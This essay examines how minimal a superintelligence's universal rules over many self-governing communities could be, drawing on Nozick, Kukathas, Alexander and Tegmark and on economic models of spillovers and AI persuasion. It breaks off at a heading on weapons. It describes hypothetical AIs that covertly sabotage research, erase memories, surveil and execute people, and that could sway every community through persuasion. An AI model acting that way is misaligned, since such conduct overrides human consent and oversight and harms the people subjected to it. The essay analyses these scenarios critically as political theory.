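# How Minimal a Superintelligence's Universal Rules Can Be, Given Spillovers and Dangerous Technology

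## A few universal rules over many communities

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Most writing on the subject is about whether people could build one without disaster. A smaller body of work is about what a superintelligence should do with its power if people did build one safely, and one recurring answer is that it should do fairly little. People would form many communities, each with its own laws, and the superintelligence would enforce a short list of rules on all of them. It is hard to say how short that list could be, because communities pollute one another's air and water, and one of them might someday build a weapon that kills everybody.

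This section assumes that the superintelligence is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its makers intended, and that it is strong enough to enforce whatever rules people give it. Neither assumption is safe, and many researchers think alignment is the part humanity is most likely to get wrong. But even if both hold, people would still have to decide what the rules should be, and no alignment technique would decide that for them.

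The governing AI is the aligned superintelligence that enforces the rules. Universal rules are the ones it enforces in every community, whatever the members want. Local rules are the ones a community makes for its own members. An archipelago design combines many self-governing communities with a few universal rules and a right to leave. It is named after a group of islands, each run in its own way.

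### Four designs

The American philosopher Robert Nozick worked out the best-known version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He begins with a fantasy in which anyone can imagine an inhabited world into being, and its inhabitants can do the same and move to a world they like better. The only worlds that last are those whose members can't imagine a better one that would also last. Nozick finds that real life differs in four ways. People can't create the neighbours they would like. Communities affect one another directly, whereas in the fantasy one world affects another only by drawing away its members. Finding out about other places and moving to them takes time, effort or money. And some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they stay.

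Nozick called the closest real-life approximation to his imagined utopia "the framework". Any group may start any kind of community, people may join if the members accept them, and anyone may leave. A community can do things to its members that Nozick thinks no national government may do, such as limit which books circulate, regulate sex, or refuse to let members opt out of sharing property equally. A central authority stops communities from invading one another, settles conflicts they can't settle peacefully, enforces the right to leave, and somehow ensures that children learn about other ways of life. It is needed because real communities, unlike those in the imagined utopia, impinge on one another, and some don't want their members to leave. In Nozick's view, the framework is equivalent to the minimal state, a government that only protects people from force, theft and fraud.

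In *The liberal archipelago*, Kukathas (2003) proposes fewer universal rules, with freedom of association as the fundamental principle of a free society. People form associations to live as their consciences tell them, each association sets its own rules, and those who can't bear the rules can leave. Associations may be as illiberal as their members like, and the society around them is still liberal because people can form associations and move between them. In a review of the book, *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, Norton (2021) points out that most liberals think freedom of association and exit are necessary, but that Kukathas is unusual in thinking they are sufficient.

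Kukathas's main opponent is the Canadian political theorist Will Kymlicka. Kymlicka values toleration because it serves autonomy, people's ability to question and change how they live, so he would not tolerate a group that denies its girls an education. Kukathas puts toleration first and has no deeper principle that could override it. Norton recounts his example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan who knows little of the wider world but has family, friends, pride in his skills and a religion that gives his life meaning. Such a man might well have an interest in avoiding challenges to his beliefs.

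A governing AI fits awkwardly into Kukathas's scheme. *The Liberal Archipelago* replaces a hierarchy of authorities with competing and overlapping jurisdictions, while a superintelligence that enforces rules everywhere sits at the top of a hierarchy. The conflict isn't absolute, since according to Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), Kukathas sympathises with some forms of anarchism but doesn't rule out every role for the state. Still, applying his scheme to a superintelligence keeps its principle but gives up much of its structure of competing jurisdictions.

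Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes a world with a wizard in place of a state. The wizard offers a map of uninhabited islands and a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives found towns where only wholesome films may play, and people who want to lose weight found one where nobody may leave an open box of donuts in the doctors' lounge. Most communities have a charter that sets out their ideals and form of government, which can be an absolute monarchy. The wizard also sets up a united government, UniGov, over all of them. Alexander was trying to solve a problem in ordinary liberalism. Culture shapes people, so "if you don't like it, don't look" is a poor answer to a tobacco advertisement. But if everyone may police the culture on behalf of everyone else, the fights that liberalism was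 supposed to end start again. Separate communities let people have the culture they want without imposing it on anyone who didn't sign up.

People now treat these three as one family. The blog post *The Archipelago* (Survey & Range, 2026) groups them with the writer Édouard Glissant and the "patchwork" of Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin under the name Archipelago Theory. The blogger's main worry is that the whole model depends on consent, which nobody understands very well.

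Only the physicist Max Tegmark had a superintelligence in mind. His book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a dozen scenarios for the world after advanced AI. In one, the "Benevolent Dictator", everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve (Conn 2017, *AI Aftermath Scenarios*). Because people want different things, the AI divides the Earth into sectors: one for learning, one for art, one for parties, many for the various religions, a libertarian one with no local rules, and a prison. It enforces universal rules everywhere and local rules in each sector. It also carries out every punishment itself, since a human who punished another would break the universal ban on harm. Anyone who breaks a local rule may choose between punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. Tegmark's example is two women who become lovers in a sector that jails people for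 homosexuality. They can go to jail, or they can leave for good and never meet their old friends again unless the friends leave too.

### Why keep the list short

The most obvious reason for having few universal rules is that people disagree about how to live. Nozick lists people such as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, Gandhi and Hugh Hefner, and asks whether one kind of life is best for all of them. The argument doesn't depend on relativism. Even if each person has an objectively best life, one set of laws for everybody will be wrong for somebody if those lives are too different to fit in one kind of community. The same is true if many different lives tie for best.

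Disagreement also matters to someone who is sure they have the right answer. Norton describes Kukathas's view that people who act against their consciences suffer real anguish, and that forcing diverse groups into a common culture causes conflict, some of it violent. Alexander adds that arguments over whether a practice indirectly harms society never end, so a political order that needs to resolve them first never will. Freedom of religion works because Catholics and Protestants can live under it without settling who is right.

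This is a good argument against universal rules about diet, worship, sex or property, but a much weaker one against universal rules on invasion or murder, where some people want to live in their own way and others want to run their lives for them. Nozick concedes that his framework is incompatible with the dreams of "utopians" of force and domination. He took a similar position late in life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he wrote in 2001 that a society should coercively demand only an "ethics of respect", which consists of negative rights, or rights against what others might do to a person.

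In his other argument for the framework, Nozick grants, for the sake of discussion, that one kind of society is best for everyone, and asks how people could find it. One way is design, in which some people think hard and draw up a plan. He asks his readers to imagine cavemen doing this for all future generations, and then to say why the reasons for smiling at the cavemen don't apply to planners today. The other way is a filter, which starts with many candidates and removes the failures. Under the framework, people do the filtering by trying out communities and leaving or changing the ones they find defective. A single pattern takes over only if everyone freely chooses it. People can also return to an arrangement they once abandoned if conditions change, which biological evolution can't easily do with a lost mutation. A universal rule removes some of the candidates before anyone has tried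 them.

This argument assumes human ignorance, and that assumption becomes weaker once a superintelligence exists. Nozick says filters are especially suited to designers with limited knowledge who don't know precisely what they are looking for. He also insists that people must really try ideas out, not merely simulate them on a computer. But a governing AI might predict how a given community would turn out far better than any human planner could, and perhaps better than a small trial would. Part of the argument survives, because Nozick also claims (without giving the argument) that the framework is the best way for people to become convinced that a society is a good one, and an AI's forecast seems a poor substitute for having lived there. The filter also works only if a community can fail without causing the others to fail too, a condition Nozick doesn't dwell on.

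Mistakes in universal rules are also harder to escape, because people can move away from a bad local rule but a bad universal rule applies everywhere. In Tegmark's scenario, some groups want more children than the AI permits, gun enthusiasts hate the ban on weapons, and some scientists want to build their own superintelligence, but no sector allows any of this. Those who want people to have more say in their own future keep quiet because they know that challenging the AI would be suicidal. Alignment doesn't remove this danger, since people can give an aligned AI a foolish rule that it then enforces perfectly.

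Leaving a rule out can also be a mistake, and even readers sympathetic to Kukathas disagree with him here. Norton agrees that liberal societies should tolerate illiberal associations, but thinks exit has to be a real option. In modern Western countries, that requires at least that everyone gets an education and that people who leave can find another way to support themselves. He also wants the state to intervene when parents refuse medical care for a child. Otherwise the archipelago might become a "mosaic of tyrannies", a phrase Kukathas quotes. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat share Kukathas's aim of protecting freedom of conscience but argue that freedom to exit doesn't protect it well enough. A child trapped in a cruel community because no universal rule protects them has no more recourse than the gun enthusiast does, and arguably a stronger complaint.

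### Counting the rules

Alexander adds universal rules as his essay goes on. The first bans war, and UniGov enforces it with an army that every community helps support. He then turns to spillovers, or externalities, which are the effects of one community's conduct on outsiders who did not agree to it. If some communities emit so much carbon that the warming threatens to destroy others, UniGov makes them stop, with the army if necessary. Under later rules, no community may send another unwanted broadcasts, and nobody may import televisions into a community that has chosen to live without them.

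The next rule guarantees exit. Anyone who wants to leave can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and if the community tries to keep her, UniGov burns the city. An abused child may not know that leaving is possible, so UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a representative to teach every child about the other communities and how to reach them. The last rules cover taxes, including a higher rate for people who use a high-tax community's excellent schools and then move away to avoid paying for the next family's children.

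That makes seven items: war, spillovers, media, exit, child-rearing, taxes and the army. Alexander nevertheless writes that UniGov "does very very little". He says that apart from protecting children and evening out taxes, it only prevents communities from using force against each other, and he calls it the perfect night-watchman state. This summary leaves out his own rules on carbon and media, which would probably give UniGov the most work.

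EverythingWrongWithSSC, a hostile critic on the forum LessWrong, listed the essay's taxes for the military, central schooling and ban on switching communities for personal gain, then asked who would serve in the army, who would control it, who would teach the class and who would write the curriculum. Other users thought this missed the point, because the islands were a model for judging whether a real change moves toward more freedom of association or away from it. That's a fair defence of the essay, and Alexander himself calls his archipelago "a sort of pure case". But anyone who gives the scheme to a superintelligence as a set of instructions has to answer the critic's questions. Aligning the superintelligence settles the questions about the army, but it helps less with the curriculum, because somebody still has to tell the AI what an honest picture of the world contains.

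Most of the seven items depend on two of them, the ban on war and the right of exit. The ban on war requires the army and the taxes that pay for it. The right of exit is the reason for the class and, at least in part, for the laws on child-rearing. A universal rule that people need only to make another universal rule enforceable is a supporting rule, and exit in particular needs many of them. Nozick asks whether a woman who leaves owes her community anything if it paid for her training on the understanding that she would use her skills there. He also asks what she may take with her, and whether she may leave to avoid a punishment she has earned. He says children are an even harder case, since a community may think it very important that its young people never hear about the sexual freedom a hundred miles away. He concludes that the principles will be complicated, and leaves them unsettled.

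Kukathas takes this as a reason to doubt that the framework and the minimal state are the same thing. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports his objections that taxes might choke off communities that produce no significant surplus, and that a state that guarantees exit must also decide what that guarantee involves. Kukathas concluded that anarchy would protect utopia better than a minimal state would.

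A governing AI would solve some of these problems. It needs no recruits, and if it can produce goods cheaply enough, it needs no taxes either, so the worry about communities without a surplus goes away. It could fly people out, house them and feed them. These optional services would put no obligation on any community, but a rule that nobody may stop a person from taking the flight would, and so would the compulsory class. Cheap transport also wouldn't resolve Alexander's doubt about his own scheme. Americans can move to Canada or another state fairly easily, but very few do so for political reasons, because they have homes, friends, families and jobs where they are. If people rarely use the right to leave, it protects them less than it appears to, and there will be pressure to replace it with universal rules about how communities must treat their members.

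Tegmark's list is also longer than it looks. He gives three universal rules as examples: bans on harming other people, making weapons, and trying to create a rival superintelligence. But the AI in his scenario also controls the size of the population for the sake of sustainability, and it gives every child a minimum education, which includes learning that they are free to move to another sector. Everyone wears a security bracelet, or a more convenient implant, through which the AI can watch them in real time and punish, sedate or execute them. With the right to move between sectors, that makes seven rules, the same number as UniGov, but the match means very little. Alexander has only five rules if the war ban, the army and the taxes are counted as one, and Tegmark's total is unknown because he offers his three bans only as examples.

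### Four measures of minimality

UniGov and Tegmark's AI can have the same number of rules and still be very different to live under, so people who ask for minimal rules must care about something other than the number. Four measures together describe minimality better. Scope is how many subjects the universal rules cover. Depth is how much the enforcer must see and do inside a community for a rule to work. Uniformity is whether a rule demands the same of every community. Discretion is how much judgement a rule leaves to its enforcer. A set of rules is more minimal the lower it scores on each measure, but lowering one can raise another.

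Another of Tegmark's scenarios, the Gatekeeper, is the clearest case. This is a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. It would not interfere in what people do about war, sex, pollution or taxes, or stop them from inflicting great suffering on one another or even going extinct. But it would monitor every human attempt to build a rival, using the least intrusive surveillance that worked. It might first spread ideas in praise of human self-determination. If some researchers went ahead anyway, it would try to discourage them, then to distract them, and if that failed it would sabotage their work, possibly by using nanotechnology to erase some of their memories without their noticing. So even one rule, enforced as gently as possible, could lead to tampering with people's minds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom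 has described a scheme that also combines narrow scope with great depth, in which everyone is under constant surveillance so that nobody can commit any of a handful of catastrophic acts.

A tariff schedule is the reverse. Its scope is huge, and it can run to thousands of lines, with separate rates for hard cheese, soft cheese and bolts of a certain length. Yet officers can enforce nearly all of it at the harbour by opening crates. They don't need to know what anyone believes or what happens on the farm that made the cheese, and once they know what is in the crate, there isn't much left to judge. Most AI researchers would find the tariff far easier to live under than the Gatekeeper.

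How deep a rule reaches into a community depends on what UniGov must find out to enforce it, not on how harsh the penalties are. To enforce its ban on war, UniGov only has to notice an invading army, which it could do from outside, even if it then flattened the invader's capital. The right to leave reaches much deeper, although the penalties are the same. Alexander forbids a community to use the slightest coercion to keep someone, including threats against her family. An embassy on the high street is a small intrusion, but finding out whether a father threatened his daughter at home is a large one. Without some way to find out, the rule protects only people brave enough to report their own relatives.

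A universal rule can allow different standards in different communities. Under Alexander's rule on media, each community decides how much contact it wants with the outside, and UniGov holds outsiders to that decision. One island may allow everything while the next bans television. UniGov has little to judge, since the communities have already decided. In a footnote, Nozick goes further and suggests trying slightly different frameworks in different parts of a country, so that each part can adjust as it sees how the others work out, although he expects some common framework to remain. That would make mistakes less serious, because people could leave a region that had a bad rule.

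Discretion is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a short rule can leave a lot to interpretation. "Do not harm others" is a modest rule if harm means broken bones and theft, but it can justify interfering with almost anything if harm includes the indirect damage done by advertising, insults or bad examples (Alexander's strict and loose versions of the harm principle). So an enforcer with a one-line mandate may in practice enforce hundreds of unwritten rules. Nozick doubts that any set of principles is both precise enough to give clear answers and complete enough to cover every case, so he expects politics to continue under his framework and says only that the central authority will settle conflicts "in some reasonable fashion". An aligned AI's discretion should worry people less than an official's, since nobody can bribe it and it has no relatives to favor. But people living under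 it would still have trouble knowing in advance what it would forbid, and on some matters there may be no neutral judgement. For example, UniGov's class is supposed to give children a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", and the atheists and the conservative Christians will not agree on what that is.

The table scores the four designs and the Gatekeeper. The scores are rough, and a reader who weighed the texts differently could change several of them by one step.

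| Design | Scope | Depth | Uniformity | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for utopia | Low: four tasks | Low, except for exit and informing children | Medium: regions might try variants | High: "reasonable" settlement, principles left open |
| Liberal archipelago | Very low: association and exit | Low: outsiders leave illiberal groups alone | High: the same principle everywhere | Low, if it is clear when someone is free to leave |
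| UniGov | Medium: about seven subjects | Low for war, high for child-rearing | Mixed: each community sets its own media limits | High for spillovers and the class |
| Sector system | Medium: three bans given as examples, and more besides | Very high: a bracelet on everyone | High | High: the AI applies its own model of happiness |
| Gatekeeper | Very low: one aim | Potentially very high: memory erasure | High | Very high: the AI picks the means |

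Kukathas's scheme is the most minimal overall, but also the least prepared for a dangerous neighbour. Freedom of association and exit give an enforcer no grounds for inspecting an island's laboratories, and the right to leave an island does little to protect people on neighbouring islands. Nozick's central authority and Alexander's army both act against invaders, but neither writer includes a ban on developing weapons at home. Tegmark does, and his is also the only one of the four designs in which everyone wears the enforcer's bracelet. He includes both in the same scenario but doesn't argue that the ban requires the bracelet.

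## Spillovers between communities

A town may be happy to live with its own smoke, but the smoke also drifts to people who had no say in it. Spillovers like this are the most ordinary reason for adding universal rules to an archipelago design. This reason is easy to abuse, because nearly everything a community does affects outsiders somehow. The governing AI could regulate everything if any effect on outsiders justified a rule, but without any rules on spillovers, a town could poison the river for people downstream.

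Some spillovers are physical, such as sewage and disease. Some are economic, as when one town's cheap bread ruins another town's bakers. Some are competitive, since a fast-growing community can crowd out slower ones. Spillovers can also be moral, when people are outraged by what happens elsewhere, or informational, when broadcasts and arguments from outside change what a community's members believe.

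### Direct and indirect harm

Most discussions of which effects should count begin with the harm principle. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) held that people may use power over a competent adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that his own good is never a sufficient reason. Mill knew that nobody lives in isolation, so he defined private conduct as conduct that affects only the person himself "directly, and in the first instance". He would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, but no one simply for being drunk. If a man squanders his money and can't pay his creditors, Mill would blame him for the unpaid debt, and would blame him just as much if he had lost the money in a prudent investment.

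Under Alexander's Strict Principle of Harm, a government may act only against violence and theft. Under his Loose Principle, it may also act against complicated indirect harms, such as tobacco advertisements, giant sodas or the erosion of trust. He thinks almost nobody wants the strict version. But in his examples, under the loose version, one person can argue for banning gay marriage on the grounds that it will make homosexuality more accepted and so spread disease. Another can argue for banning religious schools on the grounds that they will teach children contempt for gay people, and that some of those children will grow up to commit hate crimes. Both arguments allege harm to others, so opponents can only argue about the facts.

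A governing AI might be able to find out whether religious schools raise the rate of hate crime. That would settle some disputes, but it would also make the loose principle more dangerous, because a good enough observer would find that almost every practice slightly changes somebody's risk of something. Under that principle, late marriage and Sunday football would both be open to regulation. Other disputes are about values rather than facts. Someone who fears that homosexuality will become more accepted may be right that it will, but many other people would count that as a benefit.

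Mill met a version of the loose principle in the temperance movement. The secretary of a society that wanted to ban alcohol claimed a right to legislate whenever someone else's social act invaded his "social rights". He said the drink trade did this by causing disorder, creating misery that he was taxed to support, and surrounding his path with dangers. Mill thought this amounted to a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they ought to, which would justify any violation of liberty.

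The strict principle has the opposite problem of permitting too much. Carbon dioxide from a distant power station neither breaks anyone's leg nor picks anyone's pocket. It does harm very indirectly, through the atmosphere, over decades, and mixed with everybody else's emissions. Alexander still has UniGov stop it, and few readers will object. So directness can't be what distinguishes the power station from the tobacco advertisement.

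Mill has a better test later in the book. Conduct stops being a matter of liberty when there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public. He contrasts this with "constructive injury", which breaches no specific duty and hurts no identifiable person, and which society can bear for the sake of freedom. Climate damage falls on a great many people, but scientists can estimate it in flooded houses and lost harvests, while nobody can make a similar estimate of damage to the moral fabric. People can still argue about how definite the damage or risk must be, and courts have stretched powers over spillovers a long way, but the test at least gives the enforcer something to measure.

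### Which outsiders have a claim

The case for a universal rule is strongest for physical spillovers. Langlois (2022), in *Modularity, Identity, and the Constitutional Diagonal*, discusses the economist Armen Alchian's definition of property rights, under which owners may use their goods however they like as long as they don't affect the physical attributes or uses of anyone else's. Langlois points out that people can usually detect a physical intrusion easily, and that courts can check how large it is. A governing AI could therefore enforce a shallow rule, testing the water at a town's boundary without asking what the town makes or why. Disease calls for a deeper rule, because infections travel inside people and the enforcer has to know who is ill. A quarantine also suspends the right to leave just when many people will want to use it.

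Price effects usually give outsiders no claim. Langlois notes that a confectioner loses money when someone opens a shop next door and sells better and cheaper candy, but only through the price system. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and don't treat it as a real externality, since customers gain from the lower price. Mill held that disappointed competitors have no right to protection unless their rivals used fraud, treachery or force. If price effects gave communities a claim, any island with a good harvest would need permission from every other island that grew wheat. An island that cares more about its bakers than about cheap bread can protect them with a local rule against imports.

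Competition is more worrying when it works through growth. Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* describes how beings that devote everything to surviving and multiplying could gradually replace beings that also spend time on the things people value, without anyone choosing that result. He argues that under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy that changed which kinds of beings reproduce most successfully could prevent this. Differences in growth rate compound over time. If two communities start at the same size and one grows by 1% a year while the other grows by 3%, the faster one will be about seven times as large after one century and about 18,000 times as large after five.

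Whether this harms the slower-growing community depends on who owns what. If each community keeps its land regardless of how many people live elsewhere, and the governing AI prevents invasions, a neighbour's growth takes little away from it. But Alexander's wizard gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony, so the empty islands would go mostly to whichever communities had the most children. A universal rule could fix this by dividing unclaimed land and resources in advance, without mentioning birth rates.

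Competition can also force people to change how they live. Mill opposed religious laws against Sunday amusements, but he thought the law could rightly guarantee workers a day off, because people who work on Sundays may force everyone else to, until they all do seven days' work for six days' wages. An island that trades with harder-working neighbours faces similar pressure. Unlike Mill's workers, it can choose to trade less, but this will make it poorer.

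Moral outrage is the most important spillover to leave out, because counting it would give every community a veto over all the others. Legal economists call spillovers of this kind "moralisms". Langlois gives the example of someone upset to hear that a stranger miles away has sold a kidney or charged hurricane victims an exorbitant price for a generator. He accepts that the distress is a real harm, and cites Amartya Sen's 1970 result that ignoring such harms is inefficient. He still thinks ignoring them may be the best available policy, since there is no objective way to measure them and paying people for outrage would encourage them to invent it. He doubts that artificial intelligence would help, because the disputes involve fundamental values. This seems right, though a superintelligence might be able to tell real distress from fake. Even then, people could cultivate real outrage if they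 were paid for it.

Mill's objection doesn't depend on measurement. He says a person's feeling for his own opinion is no more comparable to another's offence at his holding it than an owner's desire to keep a purse is to a thief's desire to take it. His test case was the Mormons, who had settled in a remote desert after mobs drove them out. He thought their polygamy oppressed women, but he could see no principle except tyranny on which outsiders could stop them from living there under their own laws, provided they attacked nobody and let dissatisfied people leave.

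He added the condition that the people suffering under the bad law had not asked other communities for help. This condition matters a great deal for the governing AI, because a slave's own complaint is an excellent reason to ban slavery on her island, while the distress of people on other islands is a poor one. Her complaint belongs with the rules on exit and on how communities treat their members, and it would be just as strong if nobody outside her community had heard of her.

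### Bargaining instead of rules

Even a definite physical spillover might not need a universal rule, because the communities could settle it between themselves. Coase's insight in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), as Langlois explains it, was that harm runs in both directions. Most economists had concluded from the standard example of a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours that the law should make the owner liable for the damage. But while a confectioner's noisy machines harm the doctor next door, giving the doctor a right to quiet would harm the confectioner. When bargaining costs nothing, the two will reach an efficient deal whichever of them has the right.

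In a worked example published by the Dallas Fed, a railroad's liability for damaging a farmer's crop affects how much each of them earns but not how many trains run. With one train a day, the railroad earns $100 and the farmer earns $90 after the crop damage. A second train would raise the railroad's profit to $150 but cut the farmer's to $30, lowering their total from $190 to $180. If the railroad isn't liable, the farmer can pay it $51 not to run the second train. The railroad then has $151 and the farmer has $39, so both are better off than with two trains. If the railroad is liable, it runs only one train anyway, because the second would earn it $50 more but add $60 in damages.

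This breaks down when there are many parties. Suppose a factory earns 60 from a process that costs each of 100 communities 1. Everyone would be better off if each community paid the factory 0.7 to stop. But each would rather let the other 99 pay, and if enough of them refuse, the factory keeps running. Giving the communities a right to clean air doesn't solve the problem. If the process earns 150, the factory should buy permission from each community for 1. But the last community to sign can demand nearly the whole profit, so every community will want to be last. If all 100 communities affect one another, bargaining in pairs would also require 4,950 separate agreements.

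A governing AI could make bargaining between communities much easier by measuring the smoke that drifts from one to another, drafting contracts and enforcing them. But communities could still gain by holding out for better terms, unless the AI worked out what each would really accept and imposed that settlement, which would in effect be a universal rule.

### Three communities and a charge

If bargaining fails, the governing AI can leave each community to decide for itself, require the same of everyone, or put a price on the damage. The American economist Wallace Oates gave the classic argument for local decisions in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. Suppose a public service benefits only the people who live where it is provided, and a central government can't provide it more cheaply than a local one. Then, according to what economists call the decentralization theorem, letting each place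 choose its own level works at least as well as setting a single level for all of them, and better if people's tastes differ. The theorem assumes that the central government would set one level everywhere, which is reasonable for a ministry but not for a superintelligence that could tailor the service to each town. It also assumes no spillovers.

A small model shows the effect of spillovers. Each of n communities chooses an amount x of some activity, such as burning coal. It gains a·x − x²/2, where a measures how much it values the activity, so each extra unit is worth less than the last. Each unit also does damage k to each of the n − 1 other communities. A community that ignores this damage chooses x = a, the point where another unit is worth nothing to it. The best amount for everyone together is lower, at x = a − (n − 1)k. A community that misses this amount by m units causes a total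 loss of m²/2.

If communities choose for themselves, each one overshoots by (n − 1)k and causes a loss of ½((n − 1)k)². If the AI requires the same amount from everyone, the best requirement is the average of a minus (n − 1)k. Each community then misses its own best amount by the difference between its a and the average, so the average loss is half the variance of a. If the AI instead charges (n − 1)k per unit and lets communities choose, each one chooses its best amount and there is no loss.

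The table gives the results for three communities with a = 8, 10 and 12.

| Rule | Amounts at k = 0.5 | Total loss | Amounts at k = 1.5 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each community chooses | 8, 10, 12 | 1.5 | 8, 10, 12 | 13.5 |
| Same amount for all | 9, 9, 9 | 4 | 7, 7, 7 | 4 |
| Best common ceiling | 8, 10, 11 | 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 4 |
| Charge per unit | 7, 9, 11 | 0 | 5, 7, 9 | 0 |

Leaving the communities alone is better than making them all burn the same amount of coal when the damage is small, and worse when it is large. The two are equally bad when k is about 0.82. A ceiling burdens communities less than a required amount because those that want to burn less can, and when the damage is low it restrains only the community that wants to burn the most. The charge is best in every case, and it still lets communities differ. At k = 1.5, one burns nearly twice as much coal as another.

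The AI also needs less information to set the charge than to choose the best common amount, which depends on how much the communities value coal on average. For the charge, it needs to know only the damage per unit and how much coal each community burns, not whether they burn it for steel, warmth or a religious festival.

Someone still has to enforce the charge. At k = 1.5, with no rule at all, the three communities end up with −1, 20 and 45 after subtracting everyone's damage. If each community pays the charge to the communities it harms, they end up with 12.5, 24.5 and 40.5. The total is higher, but the community that most likes coal is worse off and would vote against the charge, so a treaty that needs everyone's signature would fail unless the others paid that community to sign.

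The deterrent works the same way whoever receives the money, as Alexander noticed with his proposed tax on people who move away from high-tax communities. He didn't want a lesbian who had fled Christiantopia to keep funding it, so he suggested that she could pay UniGov instead.

Mill held that a tax on drink meant only to make it harder to get differs from a ban only in degree, and is justified only if a ban would be. A charge on coal smoke passes this test because the smoke harms outsiders, but the charge has to match the harm. If the governing AI raised it further because it thought coal-burning towns were ugly, it would be using the charge to impose its own taste.

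### Where charges fail

In the model, every unit does the same damage, but in practice the damage often varies. A lake may absorb some sewage with little harm and then die when the load passes a certain point. Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* compared charges with fixed limits for a regulator that must choose before it knows exactly how much people value the activity. Suppose, for one community, that each unit does more damage than the one before by an amount s. If the variance of the regulator's uncertainty about a is σ², the charge does better than the limit on average by ½σ²(1 − s). When s is zero, the charge's advantage is half the variance, as in the three-community model. When s is greater than 1, the limit does better, because if the community turns out to want coal more than expected, a charge lets it burn far more than planned, and those extra units do the most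 damage.

A fixed limit on the total doesn't require everyone to live the same way either. At k = 1.5, the governing AI could issue 21 permits for the three communities and let them trade. The permits would sell for 3 each, and the communities would again burn 5, 7 and 9 units. A superintelligence could probably estimate the value of a better than a ministry could, and could adjust a charge every hour, so Weitzman's problem would be less serious for it. But no charge works for a harm so large that nobody could pay for it, which is the main difficulty with weapons.

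Charges also fail when nobody can quantify k, and they fail worse when people disagree about whether k is a harm at all. If a missionary converts a young man, his parents may feel they have lost a son, while he believes he has been saved. The governing AI could know every fact about the conversion and still not know whether to charge the missionary or reward him.

### Persuasion as a spillover

Until recently, an archipelago design could treat persuasion as harmless. Mill saw it as the alternative to force, so people who disliked Mormon polygamy could send missionaries to preach against it. Alchian's physical test doesn't cover persuasion. Langlois notes that if he puts up a giant sign disparaging his neighbour, he harms the neighbour without anything crossing the property line, yet the neighbour may have no right to stop him. Alexander is stricter and calls unwanted media "memetic contamination",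 which is why UniGov has a rule against it.

AI makes the question harder, because it may now persuade people better than any human can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, mostly on British policy questions, with 6,923 participants. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to change their minds, and rated it again. The AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the topics and had been paid to prepare. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save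 the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants felt the partner had lied.

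When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The donation effect had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants had signed up for paid online surveys and were talking to strangers. One visit from a foreign missionary AI would probably not change an island much. But Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the real consequences may depend on how often people talk to these systems, so an island whose young people chat every day with an AI run from the next island might change more.

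A universal rule that protects that island without intruding on everybody's conversations is hard to find. A ban on lying seems relatively minimal, and Mill's private sphere requires consent to be "undeceived". But accurate claims persuade people too, and the enforcer would have to judge the truth of political and religious arguments, which is about as much discretion as a rule can give. Requiring AIs to identify themselves would be easy, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that such labels don't make messages less persuasive. A ban on using personal data to tailor arguments might not do much either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting findings, with one group concluding that messages tailored to a person's psychology work much better and another finding only small effects.

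The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests a more promising rule, a limit on how much text an AI may send across a border per minute. The governing AI could enforce it without reading the text. But a slowed-down AI would still be as persuasive as a coached champion debater and could talk to a million people at once, so the limit might also have to apply to its total output across all conversations. The rule would slow down a doctor's answers and a teacher's lessons too, unless the governing AI made exceptions, which would require it to know what people were talking about.

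Alexander's solution is to let communities choose, but it is less clear what happens when a community and its members disagree. Suppose a religious island blocks outside AIs and a nineteen-year-old there wants to talk to one. If the governing AI enforces the block, it has to monitor her messages for the elders. If it instead lets each adult decide whether to block outside AIs, it needs to see much less, but the elders lose the protection they asked for, because their members' curiosity is what worries them. A design with a meaningful right of exit probably has to let her talk to outside AIs, at least enough to learn what she would be leaving for.

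The governing AI could also influence the communities. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, the people who build and control it could tilt debates by deciding which positions it will argue for. A superintelligence that enforced the archipelago's rules would be the most persuasive speaker on every island, and it would also teach the children's class. A limit on persuasion that applied only to the communities would not cover the superintelligence, which would be best able to make them all alike.

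## Weapons and dangerous research inside a community

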